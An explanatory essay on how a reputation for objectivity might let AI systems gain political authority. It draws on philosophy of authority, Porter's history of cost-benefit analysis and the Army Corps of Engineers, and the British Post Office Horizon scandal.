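# How a reputation for objectivity could turn AI systems into sources of political authority

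## What would it mean for an AI to hold political authority?

Political authority is the standing to settle public questions with decisions that people treat as binding or final. Elected councils, courts and government departments usually hold it. Officials have also long settled disputes by citing a number, a formula or a standard procedure, on the ground that nobody stands to gain from a calculation. AI systems now play a similar role. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) lists tax auditing, social services, immigration and criminal justice among the government work that relies partly on automated systems. If people come to believe that such systems are objective, the systems might acquire political authority themselves. Whether this is happening is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing the several meanings of "authority" and "objective".

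A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A city can afford one new hospital, and two districts, North and South, both want it. The council, tired of accusations of favouritism, asks an AI system which district should get the hospital, and the system answers North.

### Power, persuasion, authority and legitimacy

Lazar defines power over people as the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, by changing how well their lives go, their options, or what they believe and want. The hospital decision is plainly an exercise of power over the residents of South, who face longer ambulance journeys. Who holds that power depends on who is in control. A system that applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, in which case the people who installed it hold the power. Lazar accepts that a system itself exercises power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs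 at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. A system that gives a council a single answer, which the council can reject, is far from that point.

If the residents of South drop their objection because the system's figures on travel times convince them, they have been persuaded. Arendt (1961), in *Between Past and Future*, held that persuasion and authority exclude each other, because persuasion takes place between equals and works by argument: "Where arguments are used, authority is left in abeyance." She also thought that the use of force shows authority has failed. Authority, in her sense, exists when people comply without being threatened or convinced. Falltide's *What Was Authority?*, an essay on Arendt, quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen's description of the original Roman concept as "more than advice and less than a command", which fits a recommendation that a council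 feels unable to ignore. Arendt thought this kind of authority had disappeared from the modern world. She argued that it had always depended on a source outside politics that the rulers had not made, such as natural law or divine commandment. People could mistake a machine's answer for such a source, even though a company built the machine and the council chose the question.

Being believed also differs from being obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes authorities whose judgments give people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from those whose directives give people a reason to act. Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed on a subject because one is thought to know more, while practical authority is the standing to tell others what to do and be obeyed. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses a demanding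 definition of epistemic authority, which requires that the authority actually be better placed to judge than the person relying on it, and that this person correctly believe so. Lange argues that some AI systems already meet this definition in particular domains, such as reading medical scans.

The hospital system might also qualify if it forecasts emergency admissions better than the city's planners do, but its authority would then cover only admissions. The council asked which district *should* get the hospital. That depends partly on how to weigh the needs of many moderately ill people against those of a smaller number who live far from help, which skill at forecasting does not settle. People can easily miss the shift from one question to the other because a single answer covers both.

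According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists agree that people who follow an authority have a reason to do so that comes from the source of the directive and not from its content. A fairly sharp test of whether the system has practical authority is therefore what the council would have done if the answer had been South. If it would have built in South, the system's answer decided the matter. If it wanted North all along and would have shelved a report favoring South, the council used the system as cover, and the system has no practical authority.

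Legitimacy means the rightfulness of authority, as distinct from people's acceptance of it, but people use the word in different ways, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber used it for people's belief in a regime, while most political philosophers use it for an actual justification. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows the sociologists and argues that good performance does not by itself bring acceptance. Social media companies greatly widened people's access to an audience, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Residents of South could likewise concede that the forecast was excellent and still ask who gave a software supplier a say. Surveys and experiments can show whether residents accept the answer but not whether they should,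 so philosophers have devised separate tests of rightful authority.

### Three meanings of "objective"

To call a result objective is partly to recommend it. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) summarizes the common force of the word as "I endorse this and you should too" and distinguishes eight senses of it, none of which reduces to another. Three broad meanings matter most in public disputes. A result may be accurate, impartial between the parties, or produced by fixed rules that give the same result whoever applies them. Historians call the ideal of excluding personal judgment through such rules mechanical objectivity.

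Suppose the city's system is a simple formula that scores each district out of ten for medical need and for distance from existing hospitals, then takes a weighted average. North gets 8 for need and 4 for distance, and South gets 5 and 9.

| Weight on need | Weight on distance | North | South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 | North |
| 50% | 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 | South |

Any clerk who applies a given row will reach the same totals, so both rows are objective in the sense of following fixed rules. But they produce different winners, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either pair of weights. A council majority from North could choose the first row for its own benefit and then truthfully report that the calculation involved no human discretion. Douglas makes the general point that rigid procedures remove the judgment of the individual who applies them, while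 values remain in the choice of inputs and thresholds.

Fixed rules do not guarantee accuracy either. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a widely used American healthcare algorithm that used past spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Although it applied the same rule to everyone, it underestimated the needs of Black patients because hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on them. A city that measured "medical need" by past spending would repeat the mistake in any district where people had gone without care.

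Other combinations are also possible. A coin toss is impartial and follows a fixed rule, but it carries no information about who is ill. A consultant paid by a South landowner might produce a flawless study of travel times and leave out everything else. The study would be accurate about travel times but thoroughly biased. An experienced public health doctor with no tie to either district might judge the matter well without being able to write down a rule. Impartiality is also not always desirable. Douglas describes a neutral position as one balanced across a range of values, and notes that balance is a poor guide when one end of the range is racist.

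Much of the worry about AI and authority is that people see evidence that a system is objective in one of these senses and assume it is objective in the others.

### Formulas, risk scores and language models

The evidence on this subject concerns three different kinds of system. Lazar argues that many of the same ethical and political issues arise whether a system runs on hand-written rules, simple regression or a deep neural network. That seems right for questions about who controls a decision, but the differences matter more for questions about why people believe a system.

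A scoring formula is the kind of thing listed in the table. People choose its factors and weights, and a resident can check the sum by hand and dispute the weights.

To build a trained risk score, developers supply records of past cases, and a program finds the weights that best predict a recorded outcome, such as emergency admissions in the following year. People choose the records and the outcome, but not the individual weights. The same inputs normally give the same score, so the method keeps the appeal of fixed rules, though the public may be unable to examine those rules. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of COMPAS, a score that informs US decisions about whether to detain people before trial. Its owner, the company Northpointe, kept the algorithm secret.

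A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and produces arguments in ordinary language. The council could type in its question and receive a page of reasons for choosing North. The answer may change if the council rewords the question or asks it again, so a language model lacks the repeatability that made formulas attractive. Any reputation it has for objectivity must rest on something else, perhaps its even tone or the belief that a machine has no stake in the result. Arendt's distinction between authority and persuasion is also harder to apply to a language model, because it supplies arguments along with its answer. To tell whether people were persuaded by the arguments or deferred to the model, one would have to find out whether they would have accepted the same arguments from a council officer.

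### A path from reputation to authority

The hospital system might go from giving a single answer to holding real political authority in five steps: people distrust human decision-makers; they believe the AI has no side; they get into the habit of deferring to it; institutions build on its answers; and disagreeing with it becomes harder. Each step could fail independently of the others, and each needs its own evidence.

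**Distrust of human decision-makers.** The historian Theodore Porter, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarises, argued that weak officials turn to numbers. Administrators whose judgment nobody questions don't need a formula. If the same holds for AI, councils under suspicion will probably adopt such systems sooner than secure ones, and residents who think the council is corrupt will probably be the most willing to let a machine choose. But their distrust could also extend to the software, since a resident who believes that the council rigs its contracts may well conclude that it rigged the software purchase.

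One step toward political authority is the **belief that the AI has no side**, which people can hold whether or not the system is neutral. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues hold that the standing of AI systems depends on apparent neutrality, objectivity and efficiency, and that this is a fragile basis. A good test would give people identical recommendations, attribute some to an AI and others to a human planner, and see which they accept. It would also have to separate perceived neutrality from perceived competence, since people might prefer the AI's answer only because they think it is better at calculation. Evidence that people think an AI shares its maker's politics, or that supporters of rival parties disagree about which way it leans, would count against this step.

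**Habitual deference.** Lange distinguishes letting an AI's output replace one's own reasons from adding it to them as further evidence, perhaps weighty evidence. Only replacement is deference in the sense used here. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports early data from 610 people in Italy, recruited outward from computer science students in Milan. Respondents who trusted automation more were also more open to seeing it replace experts, with a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between trust in automation and preferring an AI's judgment in criminal cases was 0.18. Both links are weak, and the stronger accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's rankings. The respondents were young and probably technically minded, and the survey, conducted between late 2022 and early 2024, recorded what they said they would do rather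 than what they did.

The losing district's behaviour would be more informative. If residents of South accept the answer even though it goes against their interests and their own knowledge of the area, they are deferring to the system. If each district cites the system only when the answer favours it, they are showing what researchers call selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches existing beliefs. The system then gives each side arguments to use but doesn't settle their disputes.

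**Institutions that build on its answers.** Once the council has chosen North, planners may route buses to the site and write the system's forecasts into the next budget. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how organisations redesign procedures around a system and train staff to work with it, until removing it would be disruptive. Signs of this would include regulations that require the system's output as an input, or a rule that officials must justify departing from it but not following it. Market power could also explain such dependence, and would have to be ruled out. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that an institution can exercise authority because of its market position even when it lacks the knowledge that would earn it. A city locked into one supplier's software may keep depending on it even if nobody believes it is neutral, and a reputation for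 objectivity would not have caused that dependence.

Institutions can also stop using an algorithm. In 2020 the British government used one to assign grades to pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. After a public outcry, it dropped the results and returned to teachers' assessments. One reversal does not refute the claim that institutions come to depend on such systems, but if governments could generally withdraw this quickly, the dependence would be weak.

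**Disagreeing becomes harder.** In the last stage, planners can follow the system without any support but need a rival model and a lawyer to dispute it. Decisions become less contestable, meaning that the people affected are less able in practice to challenge them and have them reconsidered. Researchers could track how long appeals take, how much they cost, and whether officials face worse consequences for overruling a correct answer than for following a wrong one. Cheap appeals that regularly succeeded would stop the system's reputation from turning into political authority at this stage, however much people admired it. A low rate of overruling is weak evidence by itself, because officials would also rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right. The most useful cases to study are those in which officials had good evidence of an error at the time and had to decide whether to act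 on it.

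## How did numbers and fixed rules gain authority over experts?

Engineers, accountants and civil servants used published calculations to settle decisions long before they had computers. The best-known explanation comes from historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020). Porter argued that numbers gained their prestige in public life more from political pressure than from their success in physics and chemistry, the source commonly credited. On this account, officials and professions adopted strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrusted them and they lacked the standing to insist on their own judgment. If that is right, a method of calculation can gain political authority without being especially accurate, because its appeal depends partly on how much people distrust expert judgment.

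### Rules as a substitute for trust

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, used taxation to show why governments rely on rules instead of expert judgment. If a government simply told citizens to contribute their fair share, people would dwell on their hardships and on everything else they do for society. Porter conceded that expert assessors might decide what each person owes better than rules do, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect abuse. Governments therefore write detailed rules, even though accountants search them for loopholes and the authorities respond by writing more.

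Rules of this kind are most useful among strangers. Members of a small group can rely on what they know of each other, as they do in some of the most prestigious sciences. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book, highlights the book's account of high-energy physicists, who depend on finely graded opinions of one another's reliability. Researchers in parapsychology and educational psychology, who faced far more suspicion, adopted formal tests of statistical significance earlier.

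This order of events counts against the view that social scientists were copying physics, but doesn't refute it, because they may have admired physics without knowing how physicists worked. Porter accepted part of this view in a 2017 interview with Florin, *the greatest number*, saying that accountants and economists did want "the dignity of science" and took science to mean uniform, rigorous calculation. The two explanations are partly compatible. Physics may have supplied the image of rigour, while distrust explains why some professions had to live up to it and others did not.

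Porter wrote in the book that the drive to replace personal judgment with quantitative rules "reflects weakness and vulnerability" (quoted in Davis, 1999, *Why Does a Public that Hates Numbers Put Up with So Many Numbers?*). In 1885, the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play had similarly thought that hereditary aristocrats, raised to govern, had no real need of statistics, but that politicians without practical experience could use them to make up for what they lacked.

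This kind of weakness can still bring influence. Economists who prepare cost-benefit studies help determine which dams a government builds. Porter called this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". He argued that politicians tolerate it because they assume the economists are only following rules, and that critics do serious damage if they can show that an economist has acted arbitrarily or creatively.

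### Actuaries, accountants and French engineers

Some experts, such as the actuaries who calculated insurance risks in Victorian Britain, successfully defended their discretion. Certain life insurance companies had collected premiums and then failed before they could pay claims, and a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. According to Porter's account, quoted on the blog Surfing Complexity, experienced actuaries replied that no procedure could do it and that uniform rules from the state might produce "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, had told an earlier committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician straight from university who knew nothing of the business. Ravetz recounts that the actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly and that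 private understandings would work better than published standards.

Their technical argument was reasonable, because an insurer's soundness depends on things like the quality of its investments, which a simple formula can easily miss. But the managers of a failing company would have asked for the same discretion, and policyholders had no way to tell sound companies from failing ones.

American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s, and lost. Leaders of the profession said that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that standard figures often misled investors. In 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox still complained that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". But regulators feared that, without common standards, investors would stop believing company accounts. The profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating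 everything. According to Porter, accountants went on making judgments but disguised them as routine computation.

In France, the engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, the state corps in charge of roads and bridges, were highly trained in mathematics but resisted pressure to turn their judgments into binding rules. *The engineer as judge* traces how, in the late eighteenth century, a new connection between engineering and political economy let French engineers present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest. Picon contrasts them with British engineers of the early nineteenth century, who modelled themselves on physicians and lawyers, while the French saw themselves as "almost political figures". In 1844 one member of the corps, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to measure the value of a bridge by what its users would have been willing to pay, decades before American engineers had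 any standard method. Porter's explanation for the corps's resistance to binding rules, as Hagendijk reports it in a review essay on the book, is that the engineers were an organised elite with a secure place in a centralised state.

The French case shows that experts can use numbers without being bound by them. An engineer who calculates and then decides has more power than one who must accept the result. Similarly, a government could let officials decide after consulting an AI system, or require them to accept its output.

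These comparisons support Porter's thesis but cannot separate distrust from other possible causes. The actuaries and the accountants worked in different countries and different centuries, and the accountants faced regulators who had just lived through a stock market crash. Regulators might have demanded standard accounts even from a well-respected profession, because investors needed to compare thousands of companies.

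### How the Army engineers came to need a formula

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees, dams and navigation channels, is a better test because the same agency was first trusted and later challenged. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, and it had little need for standard methods. The members of Congress who oversaw it were eager to win projects for their own districts and did not look closely at its calculations.

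In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major river basins. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps used some estimates of benefits and costs in those studies to discipline its growing programmes. In 1934 the Natural Resources Board recommended benefit-cost analysis, partly to distribute the benefits and costs of public works equitably, according to EDF's *Equity and Benefit Cost Analysis Post Workshop Summary* (2023). The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Porter, whom the National Academies quote, called the act an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

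The act counted benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", so a dollar gained by a large landowner counted as much as a dollar gained by a tenant farmer. With this rule, Congress made a moral choice about distribution for every later project.

The law didn't spell out how to measure a benefit, but opponents of the Corps forced the agency to work that out. Electricity companies, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, argued that the Corps had exaggerated the value of hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroad companies, which competed with canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps about its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. Porter notes that these opponents rarely won, but they made it very hard for the agency to defend its use of discretion.

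Rival agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive required the choice of agency to depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits. But each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. Small and large farmers took up the competing figures, as Ravetz notes, and by 1940 the process was out of control. The open fight lasted more than a decade.

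Both sides agreed that a calculation should settle the dispute, but it failed to do so. Neither agency had a reason to accept the other's figures, and nobody had yet imposed a common method. The agencies tried to negotiate one. When that failed, they looked to economic theory for a justification that no single agency controlled, and the government brought in academic economists. The 1950 Green Book set out common practices, and the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts supervised their use. Livingstone's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* quotes Porter's conclusion that the cause was "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust" and not the ambition of experts. The Kings River case suggests that cost-benefit analysis owed much of its authority to the institutions that enforced a single version of it.

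It is less clear that the rules restrained the Corps. In an interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a veteran of both agencies doubted that later refinements had improved the answers: "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers." The veteran also observed that a member of Congress cares less about the ratio for a project at home than do colleagues from elsewhere, who would be paying for it. Downsizing Government's *Cutting the Army Corps of Engineers*, written by advocates of a smaller state, accuses the agency of a history of distorting its analyses to justify projects. A Texas A&M study described by Professional Mariner instead criticized the Corps for leaving out real benefits by concentrating on savings in transport costs. It also found that the agency presented its figures in ways that made it almost impossible to know whether a navigation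 project deserved funding, which suggests that publishing a number is not enough to let outsiders check it.

### The judgment inside the discount rate

Even a benefit-cost ratio calculated honestly depends on a decision about how much less a benefit is worth because it comes later, which economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a benefit of 103 next year is worth 100 today.

Suppose a levee costs 100 to build and prevents 6 worth of flood damage a year for 50 years. Without discounting, the benefits add up to 300. To discount them, an analyst divides each year's 6 by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the benefit arrives, and then adds up the results. The sum simplifies to:

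present value = 6 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−50] / *r*

| Discount rate | Benefits in years 1–25 | Benefits in years 26–50 | Total | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 104.5 | 49.9 | 154.4 | 1.54 |
| 7% | 69.9 | 12.9 | 82.8 | 0.83 |

Under a rule that benefits must exceed costs, the levee passes at 3% and fails at 7%. The break-even rate is about 5.6%. Both rows use the same engineering estimates of cost and flood damage, and anyone with a calculator can confirm both ratios.

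Moving to the higher rate cuts the value of the first 25 years of benefits by a third and the value of the last 25 years by about three-quarters. The change most hurts people who will live behind the levee decades from now. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* (2003) describes large water projects as involving trade-offs between current and future generations. Economists give reasons for particular rates, such as what the money could earn elsewhere or what the government pays to borrow. But those arguments are about what a society owes later generations as well as about finance, and engineering data cannot settle them.

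If each engineer could choose a discount rate, one who wanted a levee could choose 3%. A national rate removes that freedom and gives the decision to whoever sets the rate. That may be better, since legislators can debate one rate for the whole country more easily than hundreds of separate project studies. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* treats the assumptions behind these analyses as central to deciding which projects go ahead. But a resident who sees only the final ratio has no reason to suspect that a dispute about future generations lies behind it.

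Measuring damage involves a similar choice. EDF explains that in flood studies, the Corps weighs construction and maintenance costs against the property losses and damage to nationally important economic sectors that a project would prevent. On that basis, a levee that protects ten expensive houses scores higher than one that protects ten cheap ones, even if the owners of the cheap houses would find it much harder to recover from a flood.

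### Mechanical objectivity in science and official statistics

Porter's engineers and accountants adopted rules because other people distrusted them, whereas the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described scientists who came to distrust themselves. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) examines scientific atlases, the illustrated reference works that taught botanists, anatomists and others what to look for. In the eighteenth century, an atlas maker would examine many specimens and direct an artist to draw an ideal type, without the flaws of any individual plant or skeleton. Daston and Galison call this ideal "truth to nature". By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists had begun to worry that it let experts' own theories and tastes influence the images too much. Mechanical objectivity in its original scientific setting was the practice they turned to, in which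 they used photographs, tracing instruments and strict procedures to try to record each specimen with its imperfections.

The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes that drops of liquid make, working from the image that a brief flash of light left in his eye. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes, but when he managed to photograph splashes in the 1890s, many turned out to be lopsided. He had seen irregular ones before but had set them aside as accidents. Worthington was an honest and skilled observer, and no outsider had accused him of bias, but the photographs showed that he had been making an error for years.

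The unedited images favoured by mechanical objectivity include noise and instrument faults, and they can be hard to use. In the twentieth century, makers of atlases of X-rays and brain-wave recordings increasingly relied on what Daston and Galison call trained judgment. Specialists learned through practice to recognise patterns they could not fully reduce to rules. Older ideals, including mechanical objectivity, survived alongside trained judgment.

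The statistician Karl Pearson connects this history with Porter's. Pearson wrote in *The Grammar of Science* (1892) that the scientist should strive for "self-elimination" in judgment, which he treated as a moral discipline. But Porter told Florin that Pearson also regarded calculation as a professional art and complained about young scientists who just followed textbooks. American social scientists, who had less social standing than European elites, applied statistical methods more mechanically.

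They also made the methods look more unified than they were. Statisticians disagreed, often bitterly, about how to test a hypothesis, with R. A. Fisher favouring one approach and Jerzy Neyman and Pearson's son Egon a rival one. According to Porter, psychologists, sociologists and economists wrote textbooks that blended these approaches and presented the result simply as statistics, and students learned that departing from it was sloppy or dishonest. Some readers thus trusted "the statistical method", although statisticians themselves did not recognise it as a single method.

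Official statistics also depend on agreed categories. In *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières examined how states create them. To produce an unemployment rate, a statistical office must decide whether to include someone who wants a job but has stopped looking for one. Once it has sorted millions of people by the same definition, ministers and trade unions can argue about unemployment as if it were something anyone could measure. Desrosières compared France, Britain, Germany and the United States and found that their political institutions shaped their statistics, but he did not conclude that the figures were fictions. People need fairly stable categories to argue about social conditions, even to argue that the government has drawn the categories badly.

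### What reviewers accepted and questioned

Porter's book attracted more than 40 reviews. Hagendijk reports that many reviewers liked it and some despised it. The sociologist Trevor Pinch, writing in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1996, thought its most important achievement was to compare how different fields actually use numbers and so undermine the idea that a science gains prestige by becoming more mathematical. Ravetz defended the book against the likely charge that it simply attacked scientific objectivity, since its cases vary widely in why people turned to numbers and how well that worked.

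Ravetz worried more than Porter about bad numbers. He argued that when analysts conceal how uncertain their inputs are, their outputs become meaningless, and people end up believing numbers only because they are numbers. His example was the calculations that supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. He contrasted these with environmental risk assessment, where experts argue openly about how values and assumptions affect the results, and he thought this candour had strengthened the field. If so, numbers can keep some authority after people have seen the judgments behind them.

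Writers also disagree about whether rules leave people better off. Surfing Complexity reads Porter as sceptical that they do, and agrees. Livingstone warned that the "ideology of rigor" can turn into idolatry and that mechanised judgment suppresses human agency. Davis agreed that officials can hide behind statistics to avoid personal responsibility, but pointed out that hospitals treat patients largely as sets of standard measurements and suggested that this may, on the whole, have benefited us. Expert discretion can fail too. Ravetz traced Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely to complacency in a closed, paternalistic regulatory system that had not even set up a database of affected herds.

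Porter saw considerable value in rules. He told Florin that letting a few individuals in a welfare office decide who is needy would be especially bad for people seen as different, and that this could happen without any ill will. His cases explain why people demanded rules, but they were not designed to measure whether rules or experts make better decisions. Rules that people demanded out of distrust may still have produced fairer decisions.

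### How much of the explanation applies to AI?

According to Porter, engineers and accountants hoped for objective measurement, meaning measurement on which any two experts would agree. A published benefit-cost rule comes reasonably close. It limits what an official can do, and applicants with the same figures get the same result. A critic can also repeat the calculation and identify the assumption that produced an unwelcome result, as the railroads did when they questioned the Corps about interest rates.

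A language model has few of these properties. Its answers vary because it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software normally picks among the likely ones partly at random. It calculates with billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote individually, and a resident cannot search them for the weight it gave to ambulance journeys. Its answers can also draw on whatever seems relevant to the case, as the decisions of an official with discretion would. In Porter's terms, it is much closer to the Victorian actuary, who asked Parliament to trust an experienced judgment that no formula could capture, than to the formula Parliament wanted.

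An AI system that has learned to recognise patterns from a vast number of examples, but can't state a rule for them, resembles a radiologist using what Daston and Galison call trained judgment. Yet people describe such systems as impersonal, a reputation that mechanical procedures earned.

Language models differ from published rules partly in degree. Few shareholders can read a set of audited accounts, and it took well-funded companies to cross-examine the Corps. A city could also make a language model more repeatable by fixing the version and the wording of the question and turning off the random selection. Residents could then run it again and would usually get the same answer, but this would only confirm the output. Critics of the levee decision can see that it depends on a rate of 5.6% and argue about that number. They could test a language model by changing the wording of the question,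 but its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

A city could also ask the model to draft a scoring formula, then debate the weights in public and apply the formula without the model. Officials would have to follow the formula, and residents could check it. Porter's account would then apply almost unchanged, with the model in the role of the economists who helped write the cost-benefit rules.

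Much of what Porter wrote about the demand for impersonal methods also applies to AI. Officials suspected of favouritism have the same reason to want an outside source for their decisions as the Corps had in the 1940s, and Albania's government appealed to that motive when it presented an AI "minister" as a remedy for corruption. The presumption of impotence may apply even more strongly. People allowed economists near important decisions because they assumed that the economists would keep themselves out of the result. They can assume this more easily of a machine, which has no career or home district, but the assumption overlooks the developers, who do have interests. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021), which draws on nearly two years of observing machine-learning researchers, quotes one telling colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the mathematical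 statement of what a system should achieve, and the researcher meant that the team could choose whatever goal it liked.

Porter and Moss differ on who loses power. In Porter's account, rules generally strengthened outsiders, such as regulators and budget offices, against the professionals closest to the work. When Florin raised IMPACT, an automated system that Washington, DC, used to rate its teachers, Porter thought it might constrain administrators somewhat but affected teachers' independence more. Moss argues that machine learning may appear to threaten judges, doctors and loan officers but preserves the power of the courts, hospitals and banks that employ them. These claims are compatible if individual professionals lose discretion while the institution keeps control of the system. A language model gives the institution more freedom than a published rule, because the institution can reword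 the question or change models without openly amending anything.

The Kings River dispute suggests that two ministries using different models, or giving different instructions to the same model, could produce contradictory recommendations and each present its own as impersonal. American officials responded to such contradictions by imposing a common method for cost-benefit analysis and publishing it in the Green Book. Governments could likewise approve a single model, but that would not make the model's reasoning public. It could instead spread the same error to every office that used the model. British actuaries feared this from uniform rules, and it has happened with some faulty government computer systems.

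Porter's account also gives a reason to doubt that language models will keep a reputation for objectivity. Cost-benefit analysts lost credibility when critics caught them being creative. A language model's answers vary, and any resident of South can show this by asking the hospital question twice and publishing both answers. If people value AI because they think it follows rules, such demonstrations should damage its standing. If its standing survives them, Porter's history of fixed rules would explain less of its authority.

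## What happened when officials treated computer output as fact?

People harmed by a government computer system often cannot see the assumptions behind its output, as the railroad companies could when they attacked the Army engineers' figures. In four cases since 1999, officials in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia accepted a system's answer to a question, such as whether money was missing from a till, over the word of people who knew the case first-hand. Large numbers of people were wronged in each case. The British government abandoned an exam-grading algorithm after four days, but took more than twenty years to clear most of the shopkeepers wrongly convicted of stealing from the Post Office.

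### The Post Office and Horizon

Most British post offices are small shops whose owners, called subpostmasters, run the counter under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt the subpostmaster had to repay.

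Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. Bugs corrupted branch accounts, and Fujitsu staff could alter the records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office, the supposed victim, used its own investigators and brought most of the prosecutions itself. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off accounts they knew did not balance, so that they could open the next morning. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes prison, bankruptcy, family breakdown and homelessness, and counts at least seven suicides. The public inquiry's 2025 report said there may have been at least 13.

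Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, phoned the Horizon helpline 91 times about losses he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he had to represent himself in court. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong, and concluded that Horizon had been working properly. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

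A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most of the people it incriminates. Suppose that 10,000 branches use an accounting system, that 20 subpostmasters steal in a given year, and that bugs create a false shortfall in 0.5% of branches. Investigators would see about 70 shortfalls, and 50 of them would be false. The company could truthfully say that the software had worked in 99.5% of branches, but that would be little evidence of any particular defendant's guilt, because investigators only looked at branches where the figures did not balance.

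Each subpostmaster saw only their own accounts, and several later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble. In 2009 Computer Weekly magazine published the stories of seven of them, and Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster in Wales, helped form a campaign group. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The subpostmasters' lawyers did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. By then Bates and 554 others had sued, and in December 2019 the High Court had ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times.

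Even then, the courts reviewed convictions one at a time. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that 86 were overturned at that stage. In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about Bates's campaign, and in May Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. Some people are still waiting. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 more subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Hyde describes compensation as slow and adversarial, and blames this more on the Post Office's approach than on its lawyers.

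### The presumption that a computer works correctly

In the criminal cases, the Post Office had to prove its accusations beyond reasonable doubt, but English courts presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

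Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred courts from admitting a computer-produced document as evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, and the change took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that an older common-law presumption then returned, and defendants again had to show that the computer was at fault. The Post Office had taken part in the consultation, and Global Relay reports that lawyers at the public inquiry raised a 1995 letter about the rule from the Post Office to the Law Commission.

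In theory, a defendant can overturn the presumption fairly easily. According to the Ministry of Justice, the defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly, and whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it was. Many subpostmasters might have been able to show this with Fujitsu's records of known errors, but they did not have those records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says more generally that people without access to the computer system are unlikely to get the evidence they need. The harm therefore came from the presumption combined with the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew. Nobody can say how many of the convictions would still have happened if the Post Office had been candid.

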